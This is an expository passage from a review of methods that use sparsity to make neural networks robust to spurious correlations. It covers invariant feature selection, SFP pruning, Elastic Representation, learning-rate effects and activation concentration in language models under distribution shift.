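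The invariance penalty stops working when a model has more features than training examples. Such a model can fit every example perfectly, so no environment's error can fall further, and the penalty is zero whichever features the model uses. Du and Banerjee prove this for linear models in *Computationally Efficient Methods for Invariant Feature Selection with Sparsity*. Limiting the number of features prevents the perfect fit, so the penalty again depends on differences between environments. Sparsity therefore supports the invariance penalty, which distinguishes spurious features from causal ones.

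Zhou's method learns which network connections to keep. Du and Banerjee point out that the last layer remains dense, so the method does not select features in the LASSO's sense. They also found errors in the original analysis of how much data the method needs, because it mixed up sample and population quantities. In their corrected version, the required sample size grows polynomially with the number of invariant features but only logarithmically with the total number of features.

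That result assumes a search through all sets of features of the right size. As a faster alternative, Du and Banerjee put the sparsity on the last layer. One version repeatedly takes a step that reduces the error and the invariance penalty, then sets all but the largest weights to zero. Another limits the L1 norm. They prove that their approach recovers the invariant features under standard assumptions, and report better benchmark results than earlier invariant methods, including Zhou's. Gu and colleagues proved that finding invariant features is hard in the worst case, but Du and Banerjee's assumptions exclude such cases, so the two proofs are consistent.

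Spurious feature-targeted pruning, or *SFP* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2023), aims to work without environment labels, which are often unavailable. It is based on the idea that a network fits examples with a common spurious feature sooner than those without it. During training, the method treats low-loss examples as dominated by spurious features. It then weakens the directions in the network that respond most to these examples and prunes the weakest directions.

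The cut-off is the previous average loss minus

p_o (p_i − p_o)(1 − σ),

where p_i and p_o are the shares of training examples with and without the spurious feature, and σ measures how much the two kinds of example overlap in feature space. If 95% of the examples have the spurious feature, the average loss is 0.5 and there is no overlap, the cut-off is 0.5 − 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.455. SFP would then flag most examples with a below-average loss. Some of these may be easy because their causal features are especially clear, and the method would weaken those features as well.

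The largest accuracy gains in the 2023 preprint were 4.72% over other methods that change a network's structure and 23.35% over methods that do not. In the published version (*SFP*, 2024), Wang, Guo and colleagues criticise earlier pruning methods for applying the same sparsity penalty to every example, regardless of how much spurious content it has. They note that earlier work on subnetworks had acknowledged that sparse weights do not exactly correspond to sparse use of spurious features. That work had also needed data from the shifted distribution to find the robust subnetwork.

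### Penalising the representation

Wen and colleagues tested L1 and ridge penalties on simulated features, but they designed their method, Elastic Representation, for neural networks. It penalises the learned features instead of the last layer's weights. The features of many inputs form a matrix, with one row per input and one column per feature. The matrix's singular values measure how strongly different combinations of the features vary. The penalty is a multiple of the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the singular values, plus a multiple of the sum of their squares.

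The nuclear norm is an L1 penalty on the singular values. If the network only had to keep its features close to their original values, a penalty of 1 would soft-threshold singular values of 10, 3 and 0.5 to 9, 2 and 0. The weakest combination of features would disappear, but every individual feature could remain active. The method therefore reduces the number of independent directions rather than setting the weights of individual features to zero. The squared term acts like the ridge penalty in the elastic net and is meant to keep several correlated causal features.

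Wen and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a waterbird on land. Heat maps show that a standard network used parts of the background. With the nuclear norm alone, the network relied mainly on the bird's head. With both penalties, it used the head and the wing, which should make it more accurate when something hides the head. They report that the method improves worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, CelebA and a dataset of online comments, with little loss of overall accuracy.

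Their reason for expecting spurious features to disappear is weak, however. They argue that causal features should correlate more strongly with the label because this correlation holds in both training and test data. But the penalty acts only during training, where a spurious correlation can be stronger. The penalty will then tend to keep the spurious direction, as the LASSO does.

The methods differ in what they make sparse and in how much they need to know.

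| Method | What becomes sparse | Information needed |
|---|---|---|
| L1 last-layer retraining (Kirichenko and colleagues) | Last-layer weights | Group labels for a small held-out set |
| Sparse invariant risk minimisation (Zhou, 2022) | Connections | The environment of each training example |
| Du and Banerjee | Last-layer weights | The environment of each training example, and a limit on the number of features |
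| SFP | Directions in the network | Shares of examples with and without the spurious feature |
| Elastic Representation | Directions in the representation | No group or environment labels |

### Sparsity as a by-product

Networks can also become sparse without a sparsity penalty. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, varied the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. In one dataset, each image shows two digits. The left digit determines the label, and the brighter right digit matches the left one in all but 2.5% of the training images. They tested the networks on images in which the two digits were unrelated.

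Networks trained with high learning rates were more accurate on these images and relied more on the left digit. They also had sparser activations, and kept more of their accuracy when Barsbey and colleagues removed 10% to 90% of the networks' neurons or filters. The pattern held across synthetic data, altered images and natural photographs, including Waterbirds and CelebA.

Robust networks in these experiments are therefore usually sparse, but the learning rate may cause both properties separately. Barsbey and colleagues attribute the robustness to training examples in which the spurious feature points to the wrong class. At high learning rates, networks make confident mistakes on these examples, and these mistakes lead to large corrections. This explanation does not involve sparsity. They also report that other regularisation methods were less consistent in producing robustness and compressibility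 together, so making a network compressible by other means may not make it robust.

Language models show nearly the opposite association. *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (Jin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) measures how concentrated the activations are in a model's last hidden state, the list of activations from which it predicts the next word. The main measure is the share of the total squared activation in the largest tenth of the entries. For ten entries of equal size, this share is 10%. If one entry is three times as large as each of the other nine, the share is 9/18, or 50%.

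The first version, from March 2026, presented the finding as an effect of distance from the training data. The September revision presents it as an effect of difficulty, partly because outsiders don't know exactly what the models were trained on. In Qwen2.5-7B, concentration rose with the difficulty of mathematics problems, with correlations above 0.89 in absolute value across five difficulty levels. In a smaller model, it rose when Jin and colleagues increased the number of answer options from 10 to 15 and then 20, and when the prompt contradicted what the model had learned. Longer prompts also raised it. The trend is clear in averages over many questions but noisy for single questions, and it appears mainly in the last layers.

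To find the cause, Jin and colleagues trained a small language model on artificial facts and rules, using an objective that did not reward sparsity. The model's representations became more concentrated as it picked out useful features, then spread out again for material it had learned well. Representations of unfamiliar inputs stayed concentrated because the model had trained too little on them.

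In this account, unfamiliarity makes an input harder and its hidden state sparser. Because the sparsity is only a symptom, forcing hidden states to be denser or sparser would neither make a hard problem familiar nor protect the model from a shift. The measure also describes the hidden state for one input, which can be sparse or dense however many nonzero weights the last layer has.

An experiment would have to vary sparsity directly to test whether it causes robustness. For the image networks, one could hold the learning rate fixed, vary an L1 penalty on the activations or the last layer's weights, and measure accuracy on images where the spurious feature no longer predicts the label. Comparing the results with those from a ridge penalty tuned to the same training accuracy would show whether any gain came from setting values to zero or from shrinking them.
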